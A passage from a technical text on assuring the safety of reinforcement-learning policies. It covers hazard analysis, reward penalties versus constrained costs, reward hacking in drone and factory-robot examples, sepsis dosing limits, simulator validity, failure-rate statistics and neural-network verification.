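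The increase from 55% to 95% is good evidence that training in wind helped with wind, but weak evidence about anything else. The team found a weakness, trained on it and reported the result for that same weakness. The new policy might handle the simulator's steady wind but still fail in gusts or with a delayed sensor. Because retraining changes the whole network, it could also have made the landing worse. The slides give no figures for either possibility and no comparison with a policy that had the same amount of extra training without wind. To support a broader claim, the team would need to test the policy on disturbances never used to guide training, and retest every phase.

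The choice of phases is another weakness. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to define them. They took the drone's phases from successful missions, so situations that arise only when something goes wrong, such as recovering after clipping a branch, don't appear as phases. Starting each test at a fixed distance from the obstacle may also miss problems that develop earlier. A drone that leaves the navigation phase fast and off course could reach the first tree in a state the test never includes. Some tests should therefore start from the states in which the preceding phase ends.

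The method also explains less than step 4 of STPA requires. "Too weak in wind" describes a failure but doesn't give its cause, which determines the remedy. The drone has no wind sensor, so its policy can respond to wind only through its effects on motion and position. Training can improve that response. But a wind of 18 metres per second is faster than the drone's permitted top speed, and if the limit applies to its speed through the air, no policy could make progress against such a headwind. Retraining would not help in that case, and the remedy would be to cancel the flight.

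RL-STPA is therefore useful for organising tests around hazards, but the claim that it discovers unknown hazards is harder to accept. The test grid includes only disturbances that someone has thought of. The researchers chose to vary the wind, and any drone engineer would have expected a policy with little experience of wind to perform poorly in it.

### Requirement, penalty and cost

A team can address the first hazard in any of three ways. It can require the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle on every flight within the operating domain. It can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the drone comes closer. Or it can define a cost for coming closer in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and limit the average cost. All three use the same distance, but they can lead to different policies.

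In the drone study, the researchers scored obstacle avoidance with a penalty that depends on the distance $d$ in metres. With a general weight $w$ in place of their 5, it is

$$\text{penalty}=-w\,\frac{0.25-d}{0.25}$$

With $w=5$, the penalty is 0 at the limit and $-5$ on contact. The code must apply the penalty only inside the limit. At one metre the formula gives $+15$, so a policy trained on it could earn points just by staying far from trees.

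Suppose a team trains a drone with this penalty plus a reward of 100 points for a delivery and a deduction of 0.5 points per time step to encourage speed. (These two figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting.) The drone can fly through a gap between two trees in 40 steps, spending four of them 0.15 metres from a trunk, or fly around the trees in 60 steps. The penalty deducts 2 points for each of those four steps.

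| | Through the gap | Around the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +100 | +100 |
| Time | −20 | −30 |
| Closeness | −8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **72** | **70** |

The best policy flies through the gap and violates the requirement on every flight. Doubling the weight to 10 reduces the first total to 64, and the drone goes around. But if the next clump of trees needs a detour of 80 steps, going around earns only 60, and the gap wins again. In general, if the detour takes $n$ extra steps, the drone prefers the gap whenever

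$$0.5\,n>1.6\,w$$

For any weight, a long enough detour makes the violation worthwhile, so the team must know the longest detour in the operating domain before it can choose a sufficient weight.

A very large weight causes a different problem. With $w=1000$, four steps beside a trunk incur a penalty of 1,600 points. If gusts give even the longer route a 10% chance of such an encounter, the average penalty is 160 points and the average total is $100-30-160=-90$. A drone that stays on its launch pad until a 100-step time limit loses only 50 points. The best policy is therefore never to take off, which avoids the separation hazard but causes the second hazard, failing to reach the destination.

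A CMDP removes this exchange rate by keeping cost separate from the reward. Suppose each step within 0.25 metres of an obstacle has a cost of 1, so flying through the gap has a cost of 4. Requiring an average cost of 0 per flight rules out the gap, however much time it saves. Because costs can't be negative, an average of 0 means violations have zero probability, which matches the requirement, at least in the simulator.

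If the limit is 1, however, the policy can fly through the gap on one flight in four and still meet its constraint exactly, even though each of those flights violates the requirement. With no closeness penalty, the gap earns 80 points and the detour 70, so this mix averages 72.5, which is better than always taking the detour.

A limit of 0 may also be unattainable, for example if gusts sometimes push the drone too close whatever policy it follows. The team then has to accept a positive limit or change something else, such as the top speed or the permitted wind. Many training algorithms enforce the limit by raising the weight of a penalty while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This way the team doesn't have to guess the weight, but the finished policy can still exceed the limit.

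The team should therefore state the requirement separately from the penalty or cost and give it its own tests. A penalty or cost is a design measure, and including one in the training code does not show that the drone keeps its distance. The hazard record can link the hazard to the requirement, the requirement to the penalty or cost intended to achieve it, and both to the test that shows whether the drone meets the requirement.

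### Reward hacking

The flight through the gap is reward hacking because the drone scores well by behaving in a way its designers did not want. Training favours whatever behaviour scores best, so reward hacking requires no malice or cleverness.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, give two causes. The simulator may contain a bug or simplification, such as branches that a drone can fly through unharmed. Or the implemented reward function may differ from what the team intended, as with the gap.

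Their own example is a test of a factory robot that carries parts and has a conventional controller. Reinforcement learning controlled a simulated worker, whose task was to expose flaws by getting the robot to hit him. The worker earned between 100 and 200 points for a collision and, to guide the learning, up to one point per time step for being near the moving robot.

The simulated worker often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step away so that it restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. The small rewards for doing this could add up to more than the reward for a slow collision. For example, at 20 steps a second, an average of 0.2 points a step gives 120 points over a 30-second run, which is more than a slow collision earns. Ending runs in which the worker loitered near the robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Huck and colleagues then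 rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run and saw no further reward hacking. The revised version found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 set-ups, compared with 19 for the original.

Here the reward hacking spoiled a test, but in a policy that controls a vehicle, the same mechanism could cause an accident. For example, if the reward function gives credit whenever the vehicle gets closer to its destination, the policy may learn to drive back and forth unless the function subtracts as much for moving away.

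A good score won't reveal reward hacking, so the team has to look for it in other ways. Before training, it can check whether the agent could collect each term in the reward function repeatedly, avoid being measured on it, or score higher overall by sacrificing it. After training, it can examine the highest-scoring runs for violations of the safety requirements. For example, if the highest-scoring flights pass closest to the trees, the team should revise the reward function.

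### A dose limit for a sepsis policy

An earlier medical study, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), shows how a hazard analysis can change a policy's design. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. The study adapted a published reinforcement-learning policy that recommends doses of both. A doctor first proposes a dose, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision.

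Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used SHARD, rather than STPA, to analyse the delivery of vasopressors. SHARD applies guide words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information. One hazard they found was a sudden change between consecutive doses. The concentration of a common vasopressor in the body halves within seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

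The analysis listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a doctor trusting the computer too much. Five concerned the policy's design and training, including inputs that described the patient inadequately and a badly chosen cost function (the quantity that training minimises, not the cost in a CMDP). The team wrote a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice, and five lower-level requirements to support it.

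In a test set of 2,160 patients, clinicians made at least one dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 3% of patients, while the learned policy recommended at least one for 35%.

The team gave the policy an extra input, the change from the previous dose, and added a term to the cost function that penalised jumps of more than 0.75. After retraining, the proportion fell from 35% to 8%. The extra input matters because a policy can only learn to avoid a penalised situation if it can recognise that situation from its inputs.

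The team judged that the policy now met the requirement, although 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The requirement did not define "close to" numerically, so nobody could say in advance what result would count as a failure. The threshold also misses some large dose changes. The policy chooses among five dose levels, typically 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the threshold, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which is neither penalised nor counted. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a very small dose first, and the patient would still undergo nearly the same sudden increase.

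*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same work, found that the original policy had a higher estimated value than the modified one. A team that chose by predicted return alone would have picked the policy with over four times as many patients exposed to sudden dose changes. Both evaluations used recorded patients, whose condition at each step reflected the treatment that doctors had given, so they show what a policy would recommend in those situations but not how patients would fare if doctors followed it.

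Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried a reward penalty on a related policy, the AI Clinician. They defined four unsafe scenarios, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, and chose a penalty of 30 points by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, unsafe recommendations fell by only 6%, from 20,079 to 18,929. The clinicians themselves made 21,489 unsafe decisions.

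Each scenario combines measured values with a dose, so a few lines of ordinary code could detect all 18,929 remaining cases. The code should alert the doctor and let her decide, rather than block these cases automatically. Festor and colleagues note that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure, and that no clear threshold defines blood pressure that is too high or too low. The drone's rules need no similar exception to allow flying 0.15 metres from a tree.

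## Simulation tests, simulator validity and sample sizes

Each requirement from the hazard analysis needs a test. For a vehicle or drone, most tests run in a simulator, usually the one the policy trained in, so a flaw in the simulator can affect both training and testing. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the policy learns to brake late, and late braking then looks safe in the tests.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. False confidence is the more serious error because it can lead to deaths, whereas false alarms waste engineers' time. Reinforcement learning makes false confidence more likely, because a policy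 may exploit the simulator's flaws.

### What the team must show about the simulator

A simulator must be accurate in the states that determine whether a hazard leads to harm, but it can be less accurate elsewhere. Suppose the simulated army lorry brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a wet road, but the real one brakes at only 5. From 30 metres per second, the simulated lorry stops in 75 metres and the real one in 90. A policy that starts braking 80 metres from an obstacle passes every simulated test with 5 metres to spare, but the real lorry hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. If the policy starts braking at 120 metres, the same error doesn't change the result.

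The simulator accuracy the team needs therefore depends on how much margin the policy leaves. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change a system's behaviour, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can change the test result. The team can vary friction, brake delay and sensor noise, one at a time and in combination, to find which changes turn a pass into a fail, then measure those quantities most carefully on the real lorry.

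The simulator must also cover the operating domain. For each condition in which the lorry will drive, the team should record whether the simulator can produce it and whether anyone has compared the result with reality. For rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both the simulated rain and its effect on the vehicle's perception, rather than relying on the nominal rainfall rate. If the team has made comparisons only on dry roads, it has no real-world evidence to support its wet-road results, and it should either make the missing comparisons or exclude wet roads from the claim.

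Comparisons between a simulator and the real vehicle can start with the vehicle's motion. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes how researchers adjusted the physical settings of a simulator for small vehicles to match recorded drives. On a figure-of-eight manoeuvre not used for the adjustment, the typical position error fell from 0.853 metres to 0.111 metres. Testing on a separate manoeuvre matters because a simulator can match the drives it was fitted to and still be wrong about others.

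The team then has to run the policy itself in matching simulated and real situations. A small motion error changes what the policy observes, which changes its next action, so errors can grow during a run. Each pair of runs can pass in both settings, fail in both, pass only in simulation or pass only in reality, and the team should report all four counts. An average success rate would not show how many pairs had the dangerous result, a pass in simulation and a failure in reality. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for learned robot-arm policies, every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among the pairs that disagreed, 57 passed only in simulation and 10 passed only on the real robot.

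The comparison should also use a safety measure. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a learned flight policy in a second, more detailed simulator. The policy's velocity-tracking score differed by only 13%, but its average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. A team that compared only velocity tracking would have concluded that the simulators agreed. In one test on a real quadrotor, the policy reached all 12 goals but intruded 8 centimetres on one leg of the flight. Omitting safety measures seems to be common, since only 34 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed reported safety outcomes such as collision rates.

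Regulators now ask for evidence of this kind. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted an international regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, which requires credible testing, including validated virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already has a part on the credibility of simulation tools. Assessors still need to use judgement under both regulations. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examined five approaches to assessing simulation models and found that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models, with few ways to check it. An assessor should therefore ask for the paired runs themselves.

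### A parking policy in simulation and on a real car

*REAP* (2026) gives unusually direct figures for a reinforcement-learning policy that parks a physical car using its cameras. The researchers trained versions of the policy with three kinds of simulated imagery: scenes from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with hand-designed 3D models; surfaces reconstructed from laser scans and photographs of real car parks; and photorealistic scenes built from the same scans using Gaussian splatting. They kept the vehicle model, cameras and training procedure as similar as possible.

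In simulation, the three versions parked successfully in 79.5%, 76% and 82.5% of attempts. On the real car, with 20 attempts each, they succeeded in 0%, 45% and 70%. Judged by the simulated scores alone, the CARLA version would have seemed slightly better than the second, but it never parked the real car.

The researchers tested the best method further with 80 attempts in four ordinary car parks. The table combines the car-park results and compares them with 200 simulated attempts.

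| Outcome | Simulation | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Parked successfully | 83.5% | 75% |
| Collided | 11.5% | 15% |
| Ran out of time | 5% | 5% |
| Crossed the parking boundary | 0% | 5% |

The study calls the real results broadly consistent with simulation, which is fair for the success rate. But the car crossed the parking boundary in four real attempts, a kind of failure that never occurred in simulation. The researchers attribute the loss of performance mainly to errors in vehicle control that the simulator doesn't fully model. They built the simulator from scans of their test sites, so the results provide little evidence about performance in a car park that hasn't been scanned.

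Some simulators instead underestimate real performance. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success rates mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones for robot-arm policies. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in 34% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) attributes a similar effect to domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's settings over a wide range, which makes the simulated task harder than the real one.

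A team therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as subtracting 20 points from every simulated score. *DREAM* and *SimFoundry* still ranked policies in the same order as the real tests. A simulator like that can help a team choose between two versions of a policy, even though its success rates are wrong. The ranking is less certain for rare collisions, because these comparisons measured ordinary task success. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that two policies with equal success rates can differ in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical.

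### Fixed versions and hidden tests

If the team changes the policy and the simulator's tyre model in the same week, nobody can tell which change removed a failure. Each test result should therefore record the versions under configuration control, the vehicle settings, the scenario set and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the random-number generators).

The seeds let engineers repeat a training run, at least approximately. Parallel computations on graphics processors can differ slightly from run to run, and training can amplify the differences, so the team must archive the finished weights as well as the instructions for producing them. Some simulators also give different results when engineers repeat a test. The team should measure this variation before attributing a changed result to a new policy.

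The people who write the final test plan should keep its scenarios secret from the developers. The developers need to know the operating domain and the safety requirements, but not which combinations of speed, road and traffic the testers will sample. Developers who know the combinations may train on them or keep adjusting the policy until it passes.

Reporting only the version of a policy that passed a test can make its failure rate look much lower than it is, even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of encounters and the test allows no failures in 300 encounters. The policy has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers train 20 versions, none of them any safer, and test each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-0.99^{300})^{20}$, or about 63%.

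Once the testers reveal a failed scenario, the developers should use it to find the cause of the failure. The scenario then counts as training material, so the next version needs to be tested on newly drawn scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues also recommend keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to calibrate the simulator, since a simulator adjusted to match the final physical tests will appear to predict them well.

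### Why one seed is not enough

The random seed affects the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries, and the order in which it meets different situations. Since the agent learns from what it has tried, a chance difference early in training can influence everything it learns afterwards. With the same code and reward function, the agent in one run might learn that braking early is safe and efficient, while the agent in another settles on braking late because it never properly explored braking early.

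A result from one training seed describes one policy. That may be enough to support a safety claim about a frozen policy that the team will release, provided the team has tested that exact policy thoroughly, but it does not show that the training process reliably produces safe policies. The team needs to show this whenever it plans to retrain, or when it cites results from an earlier version in support of a later one.

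To estimate how often training produces a dangerous policy, each training run counts as one trial. If 20% of runs produce a dangerous policy, a team that trains once has an 80% chance of not seeing one, and a team that trains five times still has a 33% chance. A team would need 14 consecutive runs without a dangerous policy to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 20% of runs produce one.

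Testing one policy in more episodes doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026), a study of drone swarms, trained every configuration with five seeds and tested each policy in 32 episodes. This is better than using one seed, but the 160 episodes per configuration still come from only five trained policies. The team should report the result for each seed as well as the average, because the average can look acceptable even if one of the five policies crashes into trees.

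If the team trains several policies and releases the best, it should use one set of tests to choose the policy and another to assess it. The chosen policy's score on the first set is likely to be too high, because it probably ranked first partly by chance.

### What a failure count says about a failure rate

Suppose a policy has a constant probability $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes how often a weighted coin lands on heads. If the team observes $k$ failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that satisfies

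$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. If the true rate were above the limit, $k$ or fewer failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, the team uses 2.5% at each end.

Confidence intervals are wide when there are few trials. The best-performing version of the parking policy succeeded in 14 of 20 real attempts, which gives a 95% interval for its success rate of 46% to 88%. The version trained on reconstructed surfaces succeeded in 9 of 20, with an interval of 23% to 68%. These intervals overlap too much to tell which version is better. The CARLA version, which succeeded in none of its 20 attempts, is clearly worse than both.

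When there are no failures, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. This is known as the rule of three. The simulated delivery drone that flew past a single tree 20 times without failing could still fail in up to about 14% of such flights (the approximation gives 15%). To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 flights without a failure.

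### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the army lorry is allowed to fail to stop in at most one of every 100,000 encounters with an obstacle. By the rule of three, the team needs 300,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If the plan allows one failure, the team needs about 474,000 encounters, and if it allows two, about 630,000. The team has to choose the plan in advance. If it keeps adding encounters until the results look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

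Running 300,000 encounters on a test track, at five minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of driving day and night. Running them in a simulator, at one minute each with 100 copies running in real time, would take 50 hours. If the team retrains the policy after a failure, it has to start the count again because the earlier encounters tested different weights, and starting again is practical only in simulation.

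The calculation requires independent trials that represent what the lorry will meet in service. Running one encounter 300,000 times in a simulator with no random variation counts as only one trial, because every run gives the same result. Drawing 300,000 encounters from only 50 road layouts is better, but the policy may behave alike in every encounter on the same layout, so the effective number of trials could be far smaller. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that tests do not provide independent evidence when they all share modelling errors.

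The parking policy had no boundary crossings in 200 simulated attempts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its crossing rate. On the real car it had 4 in 80 attempts, or 5%. If the two rates were equal and the attempts independent, the chance of all four crossings falling among the real attempts would be about 0.6%. Another 1,800 simulated attempts without a crossing would have lowered the limit to 0.15%, further from the rate seen on the car. More simulation reduces the uncertainty from a small sample but does not correct errors in the simulator.

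ISO 26262's target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ failures per hour at ASIL D applies to random hardware failures, such as a transistor wearing out. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years, but engineers usually calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. The target doesn't apply to a policy's mistakes, which are systematic. The same weights will repeat them whenever the same situation arises, and only the arrival of the situation is a matter of chance. A computer that meets the target can still run a policy that brakes the lorry too late. SOTIF's approach of deriving an acceptable rate from accident statistics is a more suitable way to set a numerical target for the policy.

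### Looking for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on easy encounters. Targeted methods choose difficult encounters to try to find failures sooner. The disturbance grid in RL-STPA is a simple example. In adversarial search, an algorithm uses the results of each test to make the next one harder.

Huck and colleagues, who trained a simulated worker to provoke collisions with a factory robot, also examined whether such a search finds different kinds of failure or the same one repeatedly. They ran every configuration with three seeds and up to 20,000 attempts per run, and sorted the collisions into as many as nine types by features such as direction and speed. The improved learned tester found more types than random walking in four of the nine test set-ups, the same number in four, and fewer in one. In the set-up where it found fewer, the robot approached the worker from behind.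 The learned tester found five types there and random walking found seven, so a team using only the learned tester would have missed at least two. It makes sense to spend part of the budget on random tests, even when the targeted search produces many more collisions.

Adversarial search can also produce failures that nobody will ever encounter. A tester that controls the lorry's sensors could cause a crash by blinding them all for ten seconds, but the team would learn nothing from it. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable route to a failure. The search algorithm, often itself a reinforcement-learning agent, chooses disturbances at each time step. It receives a large bonus for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. For example, total blindness might have a probability of one in a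 billion, while a slightly late radar reading on a wet road has a probability of one in ten thousand and also causes a crash. The late reading scores better, so the team can fix that failure first.

A failure found in simulation may be a false alarm. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search across several simulators for failures that don't depend on any one of them. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first. But simulators can share flaws, and a failure that occurs in only one simulator may be real if only that one models the tyres realistically. The team should keep single-simulator failures on its list until it can explain them with physical measurements.

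### Estimating how often failures happen

None of these searches gives a failure rate. If an adversarial search makes the lorry crash in 400 of 1,000 tests, that doesn't mean it will crash in 40% of its encounters on the road. Nor does a search that finds no failures in 1,000 tests show that the rate is below 3/1,000, because the rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of encounters in service. The probability of the most likely crash found by adaptive stress testing isn't the failure rate either, because the total rate includes every other way of crashing.

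Importance sampling lets a team concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate a rate. The team draws each scenario $x$ from a test distribution $g$ that contains many difficult cases, and then corrects for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the scenario in service and $g(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F(x_j)\,\frac{f(x_j)}{g(x_j)}$$

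where $F(x_j)$ is 1 if test $j$ failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the lorry's encounters involves an obstacle just past a bend on a wet road. The team uses such encounters in half of its 1,000 tests, and the lorry crashes in 50 of those 500 and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%, but each crash counts for only $0.001/0.5=0.002$ of a failure, so the estimated rate is $50\times0.002/1000$, or one in 10,000. With ordinary random testing, the team would have expected one such encounter in 1,000 tests and would probably have seen no crashes.

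The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If one in 200 encounters is really a wet bend, the true rate is five times the estimate. The policy also affects which situations the lorry encounters, so frequencies recorded with human drivers may be wrong for it.

The lorry did not crash in any of the 500 ordinary encounters, but by the rule of three it could still crash in up to 0.6% of such encounters. Since they make up 99.9% of the encounters it has in service, the overall crash rate could be 60 times the estimate. With importance sampling, the team has precisely estimated the danger it already knew about, but the risk in ordinary encounters remains uncertain. The team needs many more ordinary encounters, or a separate argument that they are safe, before it can use the estimate in a safety case.

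### Guarantees without a model of the dynamics

Proving mathematically that a policy is safe normally requires equations for how the environment responds to each action, and a team may have chosen reinforcement learning because it lacked those equations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) instead derives probabilistic limits from sampled runs. The method uses barrier certificates, functions that mark out a region of states from which the policy is unlikely to violate a safety rule.

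The method first compresses each camera-like image of the environment into a short list of numbers. It then uses runs of the trained policy to fit two certificates, a strict one with a smaller safe region and a looser one with a larger safe region. States in the larger region but outside the smaller one are labelled "tentatively unsafe". The researchers train the policy further from starting points that tend to lead to those states, then recalculate the limits of both regions.

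The mathematics is closely related to the rule of three. For $N$ sampled runs, $k$ of them with violations, and a certificate with $d$ adjustable numbers, the violation rate exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability less than $\delta$ if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

With no violations and $d=1$, this becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\delta$, which is the zero-failure formula with $\delta$ in place of 0.05. Larger values of $d$ raise the limit to account for fitting the certificate to the same runs that support it.

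Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on two standard simulated tasks with 1,000 runs and $\delta=0.001$. The upper limit on the violation rate fell from 41% to 18% for a four-legged walking robot and from 48% to 15% for a cart that balances a pole. The same amount of extra training without the certificates gave limits of 45% and 43%, so the improvement came from the choice of training situations and not just from the extra training.

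These limits are far too high for a vehicle, and the correct values may be higher still. The limits come from a shortcut formula that can give smaller values than the condition above. With 1,000 runs, no violations and $d=2$, the condition gives a limit of 0.92%, but the shortcut gives 0.47%. Teams using the method should solve the full condition, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

The method also doesn't remove the need to validate the simulator. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the runs sampled during training represent those the policy will produce in deployment, and they call this assumption trivial. It may be trivial for a simulated cart and pole, but it was false for the parking policy, since the real car crossed boundaries that the simulated car never did.

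## Formal proofs and run-time protection

No matter how many encounters a team simulates, the policy may still fail in one between them. A mathematical proof covers every case in a stated set. A team can try to prove that the network's output is acceptable for every input in some region, or that the policy and the vehicle together never reach a dangerous state. It can also leave the policy unproved and show that a separate layer keeps the vehicle safe whatever the policy commands. These results differ greatly in strength, so a team that calls its policy "verified" has to state exactly what it proved.

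### One decision at a time

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the term "step-wise verification" for proofs about single decisions. Such a proof has the same form as the partial specification of the braking policy. In the survey's example, a robot's laser sensor shows an obstacle straight ahead. The proof covers all readings close to the expected ones, to allow for sensor noise, and must show that the network never gives "forward" the highest score for any of them.

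Some tools search the region for an input that breaks the rule. If they find one, the team has a concrete test case. Others calculate limits on the output. Suppose $x$ is the error in a distance reading, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the lorry brakes whenever the output $y$ of this tiny network is positive:

$$a=\max(0,x),\qquad b=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=1.5-a-b$$

Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation puts $y$ between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't rule out a failure to brake. But $a$ and $b$ are never both 1. If the tool splits the region at $x=0$, then $b$ is 0 in one half and $a$ is 0 in the other. In both halves $y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which proves that the lorry always brakes. Each unit of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, though good tools avoid examining most of them.

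Early research concentrated on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn to avoid collisions. Its design used a large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into 45 neural networks, each with 300 units, five inputs and five possible pieces of advice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a solver, Reluplex, and ten properties that the networks should satisfy. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes similar work at Johns Hopkins University on small reinforcement-learning networks trained to avoid other aircraft. The researchers considered guarantees over the whole input space too difficult in general, so they narrowed the range of inputs they had to check.

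The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard benchmark, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They were part of an annual competition in July 2026, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

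| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid for every state within set limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable for ranges of aircraft states |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to a simple approximation |
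| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The answer stays the same when pixels change slightly |

The problems in the last row concern small changes to particular images, so they don't show that tools can verify a driving policy with 138 million parameters. To prove that a camera-based policy brakes for half-hidden cyclists, someone would have to define the set of all images that contain one, which nobody can do. Policies that receive a few physical measurements, such as speed and distance, are much better candidates for verification. Memory makes verification harder because the tool must also account for every internal state that earlier observations could have produced. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem.

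Verification tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and found one from the winning tool, 94 from the tool in fourth place, and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. A team should therefore run at least two independently written tools and apply ISO 26262's process for confidence in software tools to each. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the vehicle's computer rounds numbers. The team can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property, such as that $y$ is always above 0.01 rather than 0.

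### The policy and the vehicle together

A system can pass every proof about its individual outputs and still crash. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on the ACAS Xu networks had examined their outputs, not whether aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. They divided the possible states into a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting states could lead to them. When this failed to prove the system safe, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the original system, without any rounding, also had collisions.

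Reachability analysis can also run forwards. The tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates every action the network might output in them, and applies the equations of motion to find all the states the vehicle could be in a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If no set includes a collision, a vehicle that begins in any of the starting states cannot collide during that time. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), some early researchers did this by translating the network into a form that existing reachability software could combine with a model of the environment.

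The difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose a drone is between 4 and 5 metres from a wall, and at each step its policy flies half the remaining distance. After two steps the drone is between 1 and 1.25 metres away. A crude calculation bounds the first step between 2 and 2.5 metres, then subtracts the longest step from the shortest distance and the shortest step from the longest distance. This gives a distance of 1.5 to 3 metres after one step and, when repeated, 0 to 2.25 metres after two, so the drone appears able to hit the wall. The calculation ignores the connection between distance and action, so it combines a long step with a short distance, which the policy would never do. Better tools preserve some of this connection but require more computation.

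Alternatively, the team can use a certificate like those of Prashant and Easwaran, but prove it for every state instead of estimating its reliability from samples. The tool must prove that the certificate accepts only safe states, and that the policy always leads from an accepted state to another accepted state. A system that starts in an accepted state will then never reach an unsafe one. In the 2026 competition, the networks for this task combined the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion, and had at most six state variables. The York vehicle's 48 readings would exceed that, although a team could reduce the problem to position and heading if the layout is fixed and the team can model the range sensors exactly.

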